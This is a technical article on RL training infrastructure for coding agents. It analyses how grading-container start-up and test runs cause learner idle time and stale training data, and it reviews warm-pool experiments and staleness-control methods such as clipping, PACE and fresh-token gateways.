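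The GPU time lost while the learner waits depends on the learner's share of the GPUs. Most of Amazon's runs gave eight GPUs to the learner and eight to inference. In one campaign with this split, the learner waited 73.6% of the time, which is equivalent to leaving about six of the 16 GPUs unused. Alibaba's production job in *RollArt* had one learner GPU for every five inference GPUs, so its learner's wait of up to 62% of an iteration wasted up to about 10% of the job's GPU time.

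A high waiting percentage can therefore mean that the learner has more GPUs than it can keep busy. Moving some of them to inference would speed up the rollouts, although the learner needs enough GPUs to hold the model and the optimiser's data. Alibaba's engineers adjusted the split of GPUs between the two and tuned how the inference servers reuse earlier computation, and the first 25 steps ran 1.66 times as fast. A team with a mostly idle learner should probably try this before working on its containers.

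### One delay in two timelines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agents need 600 seconds to finish a batch, grading the last patch takes 60 seconds, and updating the policy takes 120 seconds. In synchronous training, one step looks like this:

| Time | Inference GPUs | Learner GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–600 s | generate the batch | idle |
| 600–660 s | idle during the last grading | idle |
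| 660–780 s | idle | update the policy |

If the last grading container takes 30 seconds longer to start, every GPU in the run waits 30 seconds longer.

Some synchronous systems also wait for every rollout to finish before they start grading. Goyal and colleagues point out that the slowest container start in each stage then delays the whole iteration, so a slow rollout container and a slow grading container can each add time to the same iteration.

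In asynchronous training, the last patch of the next batch might reach the grader while the learner is still busy with the previous batch.

| Time | Inference GPUs | Learner GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 s | generate other rollouts | update the policy |
| 90–120 s | generate other rollouts | update the policy while the last patch is in grading |
| 120–150 s | generate other rollouts | idle until the grade arrives |
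| from 150 s | generate other rollouts | start the next update |

Grading still takes 60 seconds, but the learner loses only 30 seconds and the inference GPUs keep working. If grading took 30 seconds or less, the learner would lose no time.

Even a fully hidden delay takes up rollout slots. With 64 slots and the times above, about six rollouts are being graded at any moment, which leaves 58 for the inference GPUs to serve. The run loses almost no throughput if 58 rollouts are enough to keep those GPUs busy, but otherwise it can finish up to 9% fewer rollouts than it would with instant grading.

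Asynchronous training has measured much faster than synchronous training. Over 7.5 hours, a synchronous *LEGO-RL* run completed three steps and an asynchronous one completed seven. The synchronous run used slower GPUs for its updates. Correcting for that, it took about 1.9 hours per step, compared with 1.0 for the asynchronous run. In *RollArt*, overlapping rollouts with updates raised throughput to 1.31 to 1.47 times that of a synchronous trainer that already graded each trajectory as soon as it finished.

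These gains mostly come from no longer waiting for slow rollouts, whatever made them slow. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which AI agents run training experiments, GRPO steps waited for the longest rollout in each batch, which left GPUs below 10% utilisation for 155 GPU-hours, roughly 12% of the GPU time spent on GRPO. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made all its reinforcement learning stages asynchronous and sent new weights to the inference GPUs without waiting for current rollouts to finish.

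### Tracing what ended each wait

To find out what a team should fix when a learner is idle, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps and examined each wait. Of those steps, 1,568 came from a production campaign (campaign A) and 2,166 from three controlled experiments.

1. They identified the groups that the learner trained on next.
2. Among those groups, they found the trajectory whose completion ended the wait.
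3. They followed that trajectory backwards through its tests, grading container, agent work and rollout container, including any failed attempts that came before it.
4. They counted only the part of each phase that fell inside the wait.

For example, if the learner started waiting at second 100 and the tests ran from second 95 to second 110, the tests counted for 10 seconds. Yan and colleagues then divided the totals by the full learner-step time, so the percentages below are shares of the whole step, including the time when the learner was working.

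Acquiring rollout containers accounted for at most 0.9% of step time. These containers start early in a rollout, often long before the learner needs the rollout's result, so other work can hide most of the delay. Grading had a larger effect. The table shows the runs that created a new container for each grading.

| Runs | Acquiring grading containers | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign A, up to two test suites | 6.8% | 37.9% |
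| Campaign A, with tests run again before the update | 11.8% | 56.5% |
| Controlled comparison of warm pools | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Controlled comparison of grading changes | 4.5% | 8.4% |

Across the experiments with one test suite, including those with pre-started or reused containers, the tests took about 8% to 11%. (Acquisition fell to between 1% and 2% with well-supplied warm pools, and rose to 13.3% with the undersized pool of 32.)

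Half of the GPUs in these runs ran the learner, so the 4.5% to 6.8% of the other GPUs' time spent acquiring ordinary grading containers is about 2% to 3% of all GPU time. Running two test suites took much more, about 19%, but the comparison between one suite and two isn't controlled because the runs also differed in their tasks and training settings.

In campaign A, grading may have caused more than half of the learner's waiting. The learner waited for 78% of its time across the traced campaign, and grading containers and tests together took about 45% in the runs without repeated tests. By contrast, learners are usually assumed to wait mainly for the model to generate text.

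In the runs that repeated their tests, the trainer ran the tests again while preparing a batch for the learner. The agents in that batch had already finished, so grading had almost nothing to overlap with. The repeated tests took 41.5% of step time, and acquiring containers for them took another 9.5%. A team that repeats tests to make rewards more reliable would do better to run them as soon as each rollout finishes.

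The tracing seems careful, since the phases add up to the measured waits within 0.003 seconds and at most 0.2% of the time is unresolved. But the comparison of grading changes, which supplied almost half of the steps, lacked records of when the trainer selected each group. Yan and colleagues used a simpler rule there, and a calibration showed that it understated test time by 18% to 34%. The 8.4% in the table could therefore really be 10% to 13%.

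### Why the shares don't predict a speed-up

If acquiring grading containers accounts for 6% of step time, making them start instantly won't necessarily cut step time by 6%, because the learner may still have to wait for another trajectory.

Suppose the learner needs four groups, which become ready at seconds 120, 140, 156 and 160, and the last group spent 10 seconds waiting for a grading container. Without that delay, the last group would have been ready at second 150, but the learner would still have waited until second 156 for the third group. Removing the 10-second delay therefore saves only four seconds. The saving would be larger if the third group had also waited for a container, because a faster container service would help both groups.

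Faster container starts can also save more than the measured share. The trace gives no weight to trajectories that never ended a wait, but faster starts free their rollout slots sooner too. Those slots can then start new rollouts earlier and help complete later batches. Faster starts may also change which groups finish first, which would change what data the learner trains on and when.

The average rollout gives a rough upper bound on this slot effect. If only the number of slots limits throughput, removing all sandbox set-up time in *LEGO-RL* would let the same slots complete 2.4% more rollouts, and removing the tests as well would raise that to 6.7%. The gain would be smaller if the inference GPUs were already busy, because each agent would have to share them with more agents.

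Sometimes generation has to wait for the learner. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of warm pools, the learner started 41% of steps without waiting in the runs that had no pool. The channel that carries finished data to the learner was full 25% of the time, which stopped new generation. Faster containers can't help during those periods, because the run already has more data than the learner can take.

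In Alibaba's production job, the learner waited for data for as much as 62% of an iteration, but *RollArt* estimates that removing the waits entirely would cut training time by 22%. Most iterations presumably had shorter waits. The 22% covers all causes of waiting, including slow generation, so better containers could achieve only part of that reduction.

### Where the time goes in an average rollout

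Containers and tests look less important in measurements of individual rollouts than in Amazon's traces. In *LEGO-RL*, the agent's work took an average of 840 seconds, or 91.3% of a rollout. Running the tests took an average of 36 seconds, or 3.9%, but the median was 4.1 seconds, so a small number of very slow test runs account for much of the average.

*Dockerless* (2026) reports a similar balance with longer rollouts. Zeng, Shi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model with three sources of reward and timed 7,680 rollouts. One source ran the project's tests, and the other two were language models that judged patches without running tests. The agents took 2,308 seconds on average, while computing the reward took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the source.

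Zeng and colleagues' own verifier was the slowest reward source, taking 7.2% of the time per rollout. They had an interest in showing that this extra time hardly matters, but the full distributions support them. Total rollout times for the three sources overlapped almost completely, and their means differed by less than 150 seconds. Most rollouts took around 2,400 to 3,000 seconds, and some ran until the time limit. The measurements don't separate container start-up from the rest of the time spent on the test-based reward.

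NVIDIA's step times are consistent with this, though they cover much more than grading. Its fastest software-engineering steps took around 20 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for its other training environments. The extra 13 minutes don't measure container overhead, because each step includes both the rollouts and the policy update. A software-engineering rollout in these experiments could involve up to 100 model calls, and NVIDIA names the speed of model generation as the main obstacle to larger batches. The figures date from February 2026, so NVIDIA's current software may well be faster.

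Container start-up takes up a larger share of each step when the model generates quickly. *RollArt* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, with 128 software-engineering rollouts per step. A normal step took 366 seconds, of which 54% went to generation, 23% to the update and 15% (about 53 seconds) to starting the environments. When environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout time.

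If one step in ten had failed, roughly the rate in Alibaba's production job, the average step would have been about 4% longer than a normal one. A team that sees long steps only occasionally may gain more from fixing the failures than from making every ordinary start a few seconds faster.

The learner may also wait for rollouts it never uses. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a software-engineering run that, like DAPO, discarded groups in which every rollout received the same reward. To train on about 1,024 rollouts per step, it had to collect an average of 1,393, or 36% more. Choosing tasks of more suitable difficulty would reduce the number of unused rollouts, while faster containers would only somewhat reduce the time each one takes.

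### When grading delays the whole batch

Average times and critical-path shares can differ because a grading matters only if it finishes after other work is done. In a synchronous trainer that grades each patch at once, let s_i be the time when agent i submits its patch and r_i the time its grading takes, including container start-up. The delay that grading adds to the batch is

max(s_i + r_i) − max(s_i)

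where each maximum is over all rollouts in the batch. The first term is when the last grade arrives, and the second is when the last agent stops. Most gradings finish before the last agent does, so they add nothing.

In the *LEGO-RL* timings, one grading in a hundred took at least 928 seconds, so a batch of 512 rollouts would almost certainly include at least one that slow. If it followed a typical agent run of 708 seconds, it could finish about 1,640 seconds after the start, when roughly one agent in ten was still working, so it would probably not delay the batch. The same grading after one of the slowest agent runs could add as much as 15 minutes to the batch.

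Time limits make that second case more likely, because many rollouts can reach the limit at the same time. They then all need grading when no agents are left to keep the inference GPUs busy, so the whole run waits for the grading queue to clear.

Grading probably accounts for so much of the time in Amazon's traces in large part because the rollouts were short. Most of Amazon's runs allowed at most 16,384 tokens after the prompt, while the average response in the OpenHands run of *LEGO-RL* grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900. Short rollouts leave less time to grade other patches while agents are still working. Campaign A also ran up to two test suites, which made grading take longer.

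The next table shows the share of a rollout's time spent on grading, for different agent and grading times. The agent times are the limit used in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, the average in *LEGO-RL* and the average measured by Zeng and colleagues. The grading times are illustrative, except for 30 minutes, which is Amazon's limit for a test run.

| Agent's work | 1 minute of grading | 10 minutes of grading | 30 minutes of grading |
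|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 17% | 67% | 86% |
| 840 s | 7% | 42% | 68% |
| 2,308 s | 3% | 21% | 44% |

In a synchronous trainer where all rollouts take about equally long, these shares also roughly apply to the time before each update. If agents have a five-minute limit and the test suite takes ten minutes, grading takes most of that time, even if the containers start instantly. One minute of grading adds little when agents work for almost 40 minutes.

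Synchronous training on shorter code tasks already comes closer to the first case. In *RollPacker*, after other changes had shortened the rollouts, the reward stage took up nearly 22% of total training time because some programs ran until their test time limit. The same could happen to coding agents as inference gets faster, since generating text faster doesn't shorten a test suite.

In asynchronous training, a slow test suite can also stall the learner when the learner has no other finished groups to train on. Keeping more rollouts in progress makes this less likely, but it gives the inference GPUs more agents to serve, and finished trajectories may wait longer before the learner trains on them.

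## Does waiting for a grade make training data stale?

Waiting for a grade makes training data staler, but ordinary grading probably adds less than one policy update. At the pace of Amazon's runs, starting a grading container adds about 0.04 of an update, and a one-minute test run adds about 0.37. A test suite that runs until Amazon's 30-minute limit adds about 11 updates, which is more than the coding trainers described below allow. These figures are measured delays divided by the time between updates, because no published study appears to isolate the staleness caused by separate grading.

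### Why old data is harder to learn from

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, and the basic policy-gradient calculation assumes that the current policy generated the training text. In asynchronous training, an earlier version of the policy generated it, and the current version might produce something different at the same point.

Trainers correct for this with a *probability ratio*. For each token (a word or part of a word), the ratio is

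r = probability under the policy being trained / probability under the policy that wrote the token

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 10% and the current policy gives it 20%, the ratio is 2. The learner gives that token twice the weight because the current policy would produce it twice as often. If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1.

An exact correction for a whole trajectory would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, since the current policy would have to make every one of those choices. The product varies far more than the individual ratios do. If the ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of v, then the product over T tokens has a variance of

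(1 + v)^T − 1

If a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 1%, v is 0.0001. The variance of the product is then about 0.1 for a 1,000-token answer, 1.7 for 10,000 tokens and 147 for 50,000. At 50,000 tokens, a few trajectories dominate the update. Coding trajectories are often tens of thousands of tokens long.

Most trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio only. This keeps the variance manageable but introduces a bias, because it ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the rollout. If the policy has since learned to reproduce a bug before editing anything, an old trajectory that starts with edits mostly trains it on situations it now rarely reaches.

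Many trainers also use *clipping*, which comes from an earlier algorithm called PPO. For a token with advantage A, the learner maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the learner stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value. With a negative advantage, it stops lowering the probability at 0.8 times the old value. When the data is old, some tokens are past the limit before the update even begins, and the learner gets nothing from them.

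Clipping is only a partial safeguard. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, point out that it checks only the token the old policy happened to write, while the probabilities of all the alternatives can move freely. They use a known lower bound on how much an update improves the average reward:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − 4ξ × (expected sum of D over the trajectory's tokens)

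Here ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, and D measures how far apart the old and new policies' next-token probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the guarantee weakens as the policy changes and as trajectories get longer.

Ratios can be large even when the data is fresh, because the inference and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the average mismatch between the two from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 by aligning their numerical precision, without changing the limit on the data's age. A team whose training becomes unstable should probably check for this mismatch before blaming its grading queue.

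### Counting a trajectory's age

Staleness can also be measured for each token, as the trainer's version number minus the version number of the model that generated the token. All tokens in a trajectory are equally stale if one version generated them, but many trainers send new weights to the inference GPUs during rollouts, so staleness can vary within a trajectory.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes updating a 250-billion-parameter model's weights partway through trajectories. When new weights are ready, the system pauses generation, loads them, recomputes the stored attention state of every unfinished trajectory and resumes. The recomputation takes GPU time, but without it the new policy would continue from attention state computed with old weights. Liu and colleagues found that using state ten updates old shifted the next-token probabilities by 5.7 times the ordinary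 numerical noise.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) averages staleness over a trajectory's tokens. Suppose version 20 of the model generated the first 4,000 tokens of a trajectory, version 21 the next 3,000 and version 22 the last 3,000. If the learner trains on the trajectory at version 24, the three parts are four, three and two updates old, and the average staleness is 3.1 updates.

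Li and colleagues divide this average into *generation staleness*, which builds up before the rollout is complete, and *waiting staleness*, which builds up afterwards. In the example, 1.1 updates come from generation and 2 from waiting. With separate grading, a coding agent's waiting staleness has several parts of its own:

staleness = updates during generation + updates in the grading queue + updates during grading acquisition + updates during the tests + updates while waiting for the group + updates in the buffer

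The buffer holds complete groups until the learner takes them. For one run, *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* estimates a sample's age as 3.3 updates plus the average queue depth when the sample arrives, so a deeper queue means older data.

How much a delay ages a trajectory depends on when it occurs. A slow start for the rollout container doesn't age the trajectory, since the policy hasn't generated anything yet, although other rollouts in the group may already be finished and waiting. A slow command in the middle of a rollout ages only the tokens before it, because newer weights can generate the rest. Slow grading ages every token, because the whole trajectory has already been generated.

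Waiting for the rest of the group to finish can easily take longer than grading. If one agent finishes eight minutes before the last member of its group, its trajectory ages by about three updates at Amazon's pace, even if grading is instant.

### How many updates pass during grading

If the learner keeps working while a patch is being graded, the added staleness is roughly the grading delay divided by the time between updates. Amazon's learner averaged 160.7 seconds per step in the runs used here. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, the median time to acquire a new grading container, averaged across runs, was 6.2 seconds. The table also includes an assumed one-minute test run and Amazon's limit of 1,800 seconds.

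| Delay | Amazon, 160.7 s per step | Arctic-SWE, 11.6 min per step | NVIDIA, 20 min per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container acquisition, 6.2 s | 0.04 updates | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Test run, 60 s | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Test run at the limit, 1,800 s | 11.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The increase of 0.04 versions is an average. The container start makes about one trajectory in 26 a full version older and doesn't change the age in versions of the others.

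The same delay matters much less when steps are long, but updates vary in how much they change the policy. NVIDIA's coding runs used 512 rollouts per step, while most of Amazon's used 32. Learning rates and other settings also affect the size of the change, so a delay of 1.5 updates may mean quite different amounts of staleness at NVIDIA and Amazon.

A grading delay makes data stale only to the extent that the learner updates the policy on other data in the meantime. When the learner is waiting for the late grade, the policy can't change, so the delay wastes GPU time but adds no staleness, and the table overstates the staleness. This is always the case in synchronous training, and it was common in Amazon's campaigns, where the learner spent most of its time waiting for data.

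The table also overstates the effect when every grading slows down together. Suppose a trainer keeps N rollouts in progress, with each one holding its slot until its grade arrives, and trains on B rollouts per update. By Little's law, N/B updates pass on average between a rollout's start and its grade. This doesn't depend on how long grading takes, because slower grading also means fewer updates per hour. If the agent writes at a steady rate for G seconds, grading takes R seconds, and new weights reach the agent as it works, the average token's age when the grade arrives is

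(N / B) × (G/2 + R) / (G + R)

With 64 rollouts in progress, 32 per update, five minutes of agent work and 66 seconds of grading, the average token is 1.18 updates old. With instant grading it would be 1.0, and however slow grading is, the average cannot exceed 2. These figures assume that the trainer uses every rollout and that the learner is never the bottleneck, so real systems will differ.

The occasional grading run that takes far longer than the rest is therefore a bigger concern than the average grading time. While that test suite runs, the learner keeps updating on other groups, so every trajectory in the delayed group becomes more stale.

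### Measurements from software engineering

NVIDIA wanted its coding runs to match its production settings, which allow data up to four steps old. In February 2026, it found in preliminary experiments that data that old was too stale for software engineering tasks. This is the most direct statement about stale data for coding agents, but NVIDIA gives no scores or training curves, so it is unclear whether training collapsed or only slowed down.

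Grading is unlikely to have been the main cause of staleness. Four of NVIDIA's steps last at least 80 minutes, and a one-minute test run is at most 1.25% of that. Rollouts can include up to 100 model calls, so the policy has plenty of time to change before the agent submits anything.

Arctic-SWE, a training system from the software company Snowflake and several universities, provides better data on what causes staleness. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs. The learner used two of the GPUs, and six inference engines ran on the others. The trainer dropped any group that was more than four updates old.

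Each trajectory stayed on one inference engine so the engine could reuse its stored state. But the router assigned trajectories without accounting for load. At one point, one engine had 186 requests in progress while others had 8. Trajectories on the busy engine fell behind, which delayed their groups until entire groups passed the age limit.

Liu and colleagues then assigned each new group to the engine with the fewest rollouts and limited how many sequences each engine handled at once. They restarted the run from update 200 with these changes and measured the next 40 updates.

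| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean staleness | 3.1 updates | 2.0 updates |
| 90th-percentile staleness | 4.7 updates | 3.1 updates |
| Rollouts dropped as too old, per update | 27.0 | 0.76 |
| Time per update | 22 min | 11.6 min |

Counting staleness in updates understates the improvement, because updates also came almost twice as fast. The mean age of the training data fell from about 68 minutes to 23. The comparison covers only one run and had no parallel control, but the timings fit the direct explanation. The learner's own computing time hardly changed, while its wait for a batch fell from 18.8 minutes to 8.2.

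This experiment shows how much damage a few slow group members can do, though it did not involve grading containers. A group should wait in the same way whether its last member is on an overloaded engine or in a slow test suite, so a long enough grading backlog could have a similar effect.

Liu and colleagues also raised the age limit from four updates to eight in otherwise identical runs. Average accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 53.8% with a limit of four and 53.2% with a limit of eight, a difference within the noise. This probably doesn't contradict NVIDIA's finding. In runs of an earlier configuration, the higher limit raised mean staleness only from 2.3 updates to 2.4, so very little of the training data was more than four updates old. Arctic-SWE also trained on 128 rollouts per update, a quarter as many as NVIDIA.

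Neither Amazon nor Snowflake measured the link between separate grading and staleness. Yan and colleagues timed grading in detail but don't report the age of the data in policy updates. Liu and colleagues recorded the age but not how much of it came from grading, and their system appears to run the tests in the agent's own container rather than a separate one. A team could test the link fairly simply by comparing staleness and final accuracy with and without a fixed delay added to every grade, keeping the number of rollouts in progress the same.

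### Measurements from mathematics and other tasks

Controlled experiments on staleness mostly use mathematics problems, where grading an answer takes almost no time, so they can measure how old data affects learning but not how much staleness grading would cause.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different limits on how old the data could be. Higher limits slowed early progress, and a limit of eight updates was clearly the slowest. Yang and colleagues saw a worse outcome with a 30-billion-parameter model and one baseline algorithm. When the inference GPUs received new weights after every update, the benchmark score stayed around 0.30. When the GPUs received new weights only every eight updates, the score rose to about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. The staler data caused no visible problem for most of that run, so a short experiment could have missed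 the decline.

In tests on maze puzzles, *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* found no visible harm from training on data about 3.3 updates old. The tests lasted only 30 iterations, which is a reason to be careful with this result.

The algorithm also makes a large difference. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't use probability ratios between the learner and the older policy. Its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the time between weight refreshes rose from 8 updates to 128. That test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on short problems, so a coding agent might not tolerate data that old. But the result suggests that there is no universal number of updates after which data becomes useless.

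Li and colleagues also traced where the staleness came from. When the inference GPUs produced trajectories faster than the learner could use them, finished trajectories piled up in a pool. As the pool grew, waiting staleness rose, while generation staleness stayed about the same. The backlog brought no benefit because the learner was already working at full speed.

Their remedy, PACE, sets a target size for the pool and discards a share of the trajectories that depends on the excess. If the pool holds P trajectories and the target is P₀, the share is

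(P − P₀) / P

or zero when the pool is below its target. PACE smooths this value over time and discards the stalest trajectories first. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.3% to 41.3%, about the same as with synchronous training. An update took 28 seconds, compared with 26 for ordinary asynchronous training and 97 for synchronous training in the timing test.

Discarding by generation staleness alone gave only 36.2%, which suggests that waiting staleness did more harm. The evidence is mixed, though, because in a second test, where the model could run code between steps, the same filter reached 44.2%, compared with 29.2% without filtering and 47.9% with the full method. The unfiltered run in that test used two GPUs to generate rollouts and the filtered runs used four, so some of the gain may have come from the hardware.

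A backlog of ungraded patches should behave much like PACE's pool, except that the patches don't have rewards yet. The trainer can drop the oldest ones, but without rewards it has no way to avoid discarding the only success in a group.

*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep data fresh without a fixed age limit. Each copy of the inference model fetches new weights when it is ready, and one policy version generates each trajectory from start to finish. When a few slow trajectories are holding up several copies, Laminar moves them onto fewer copies so that the others can update. Typical staleness was under three updates. Laminar does not study software agents, so this figure is weak evidence about staleness in trainers that run long test suites after each rollout.

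### What trainers do about old data, and what it costs

Weighting tokens by their probability ratios takes almost no extra time, because the inference software can record the old probabilities as it generates the tokens. Very large ratios still need a limit. In Arctic-SWE, only about one token in 100,000 had a ratio above 2, but some ratios exceeded 500. Liu and colleagues found that ignoring those tokens gave an average accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 52.6% when they capped the weight at 2. They treat differences below about two percentage points as noise, so the choice probably isn't critical.

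Upstage ignores tokens whose ratio is too high or too low. This makes updates safer, but the learner gets no signal from the tokens where the policy has changed most.

*Adaptive trust regions* tighten the clipping limits only for suspicious tokens. In the method by Yang and colleagues, the trainer takes the size of each token's log-ratio, |log r|, and finds the value q that separates the largest 10% in the batch. For tokens above q, it multiplies the clipping allowance on the side where the ratio has already moved by

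1 / (1 + (log r / q)²)

For a token at twice the threshold, the allowance shrinks to one fifth of its usual size, so an upper limit of 1.20 becomes 1.04. Updates that move the token back towards its old probability remain unrestricted.

The best version scored 35.8% on a mathematics competition benchmark when the inference GPUs received new weights after every update, and 34.8% when they received them every eight updates. The loss is small for much older data, but this version also made the learner reuse the inference engine's internal routing choices, which reduces mismatch by itself. A drawback is that the threshold is relative, so even in a very fresh batch a tenth of the tokens count as suspicious, and the learner may clip some that a fixed limit would have let through.

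Weighting and clipping can also make old data safer to train on without making it informative. If a trajectory contains mistakes that the policy no longer makes, training on it improves the policy little, even if the update is stable.

Upstage uses a *fresh-token gateway* to avoid discarding a long trajectory just because its oldest tokens are stale. The trainer sets a maximum staleness for tokens and a minimum share of fresh tokens for each trajectory. If a trajectory meets that minimum, the learner trains on its fresh tokens and ignores the others. Otherwise, the trainer drops the whole trajectory.

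If tokens can be at most three updates old and at least 50% of a trajectory must meet that limit, the 10,000-token example above would pass. Its first 4,000 tokens are four updates old, so the learner would ignore them and train on the remaining 6,000. But the gateway offers little protection against slow grading. If the tests had taken two updates longer, the three parts would be six, five and four updates old, all over the limit, and the trainer would drop the whole trajectory.

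The gateway also tends to remove the part of a coding trajectory where the agent reads the issue and looks for the cause, because those tokens are usually the oldest. From long rollouts, the policy would therefore learn more about finishing a fix than about finding the bug. The Solar Open 2 report does not compare training with and without the gateway, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Upstage's trainer also divides finished trajectories into groups by length and takes the stalest one from each. This uses data before it expires and prevents short rollouts from dominating, but the learner regularly trains on older data than it has to.

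Another approach limits how far rollouts can run ahead of the learner, to keep data from getting old. *BiDiRL* (Tan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strict limit can leave both the inference GPUs and the learner idle. The GPUs stop when they reach the limit, while the learner waits for enough fresh samples to fill a batch. Slow grading is especially harmful under a strict limit, because it blocks the learner and the GPUs can't use the time to start more rollouts. A softer limit lets each batch contain a certain share of older samples.

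Limits that balance load seem to add less overhead than limits on age. Arctic-SWE's full runs allowed 252 rollouts in total and 42 per inference engine, and the earlier change to load-based assignment made the training data fresher and training faster. A cap on rollouts in progress should work similarly for grading if patches waiting for a grade count toward it. Otherwise, new rollouts start in the freed slots while ungraded patches pile up.

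Discarding old samples is the simplest remedy, but it wastes the most work. A trainer that drops whole groups can lose eight complete rollouts because one of them was slow. In the Arctic-SWE runs, the waste was small once the load was balanced. With mean staleness of 2.3 and 2.4 updates, a staleness limit of four updates discarded 1.8% of rollouts, and a limit of eight discarded 0.1%.

Discarding samples by age shifts training towards easier problems. Li and colleagues found that problems the model solved less often tended to have staler data, because hard problems need longer rollouts. PACE reduces this bias by rescoring text that an older version of the model wrote. If the current policy still gives that text similar probabilities, PACE discounts its generation staleness, but it always counts waiting staleness in full. Average accuracy was 41.3% with this adjustment and 39.2% without it.

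For coding agents, age limits could also filter out particular projects, since some repositories have much slower tests than others. The adjustment in PACE wouldn't help, because it counts grading time as waiting. A trainer that updates as often as Amazon's and has an eight-update limit would discard any trajectory whose tests took more than about 21 minutes, if the learner kept updating during the tests. With a 30-minute test limit, it could spend the last nine minutes of a test run on a grade it can no longer use. Such a trainer should stop tests earlier, leave very slow projects out of the task set, or accept older data from them.

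## Do pre-started and reused grading containers pay off?

Pre-started containers almost eliminate the wait for a grading container, but the experiments so far don't show that they make training faster. In Amazon's test, they cut the median wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but raised reserved processor time about 2.5-fold. Reusing containers after grading means the cluster has to create fewer, and it seems reasonably safe if the system checks each container between uses. All the paired training experiments below come from Yan and colleagues, who were testing their own system.

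### How a warm pool works

A *warm pool* is a set of containers that a trainer starts before it needs them. Sandman can use one for grading, but the pool is off by default.

1. The pool starts a few containers for each combination of task image and base commit and leaves them unused.
2. When a patch needs grading, the pool looks for a waiting container with the same image and base commit. The processor cores, memory and workspace settings must match too.
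3. The pool sends the container a health check. If it passes, the grader gets the container and the pool starts a replacement.
4. If no waiting container fits, the grader waits for a new one.
5. If no request for an image arrives within the *idle timeout*, the pool deletes that image's waiting containers.

The memory check matters because the amount of memory can change whether a solution passes. In Yan and colleagues' survey of SWE-Gym, 22 tasks from one project ran out of memory at 8 GiB even with the human-written fix, but passed at 16 GiB. An early version of the pool started containers without the requested resources, which the team noticed before its measured runs.

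A waiting container can't switch to another task because its repository and installed packages come from the task image. Even two bugs in the same project may need different versions of the same library. A pool for 88 tasks therefore consists of 88 small pools that can't share spare containers.

### Ways around one pool per task

LinkedIn avoids this problem by giving many jobs the same base image and adding each job's code when it starts, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Goyal and colleagues simulated 64 different environments with one shared pool and with 64 separate pools. The separate pools held about twice as much capacity, yet fewer requests found a ready container. But LinkedIn still puts compiled software and fixed library versions in the image, and those account for much of the difference between coding tasks. The approach would better suit collections like SWE-smith, where many tasks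 already share an image.

ScitiX's *Agent Sandbox* (2026), which is separate from the Kubernetes project of the same name, avoids scheduling a new pod by replacing the image inside one that is already running. ScitiX advertises allocation in under 100 milliseconds. That figure probably doesn't apply to a large image that a node has never used, because the node presumably still has to pull it.

Graviet and colleagues recommend keeping containers at several stages of preparation, some with only the basic tools and others with a repository or its dependencies installed. The scheduler would pick the container closest to what the task needs. The approach seems sensible, but they don't test it.

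A trainer can also start the grading container together with the rollout container, in the same pod. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox supports this with a second container, which is made from the same task image and keeps its files hidden from the agent. The grading container always matches its task and is ready when the agent finishes, but it holds any resources it reserves for the whole rollout. Containers in a pod also share a network address, so a server the agent left running could still occupy a port the tests need.

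### Amazon's warm-pool experiment

Yan and colleagues ran three pairs of training runs, each on 16 GPUs with 128 rollouts in progress. The two runs in each pair took place at the same time. One created a new container for each grading, and the other kept two containers waiting per task, with an idle timeout of 2,100 seconds. Both started rollout containers on demand. Each run trained on 88 tasks for 25 learner steps.

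| | New container each time | Warm pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median grading acquisition | 6.2 s | 0.12 s |
| Reserved vCPU-hours, pair 1 | 281 | 681 |
| Reserved vCPU-hours, pair 2 | 249 | 652 |
| Reserved vCPU-hours, pair 3 | 295 | 691 |
| Share of learner time spent acquiring grading containers | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of learner time spent running tests | 7.8% | 10.0% |

On average across the pairs, the run with the pool reserved 2.46 times as many vCPU-hours as the run without it, counting both rollout and grading containers. A vCPU is a unit of processor capacity on a rented machine, and reserving one for an hour counts as a vCPU-hour even if it does no work.

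Most of the increase came from idle containers. Keeping two containers waiting for each of 88 tasks, with two vCPUs per container, requires 352 vCPUs. At the usual pace, 25 steps take about 1.1 hours, so the waiting containers would use about 390 vCPU-hours, close to the actual average increase of 400 per run.

The pool supplied an already running container for 93% to 96% of gradings, and runs with the pool took 9.4% less time to reach step 24. But in two of the three pairs, most of the time saved came from the first step, which was about 400 seconds shorter. Saving about six seconds on the typical container request can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

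From step 2 to step 24, the average step was 8.7 seconds shorter with the warm pool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the data are compatible with a useful speed-up, no change or a slowdown. The learner's computation was also about 20 seconds shorter in the runs with the pool, which is more than the 8.7-second difference, and a warm pool doesn't directly affect that computation.

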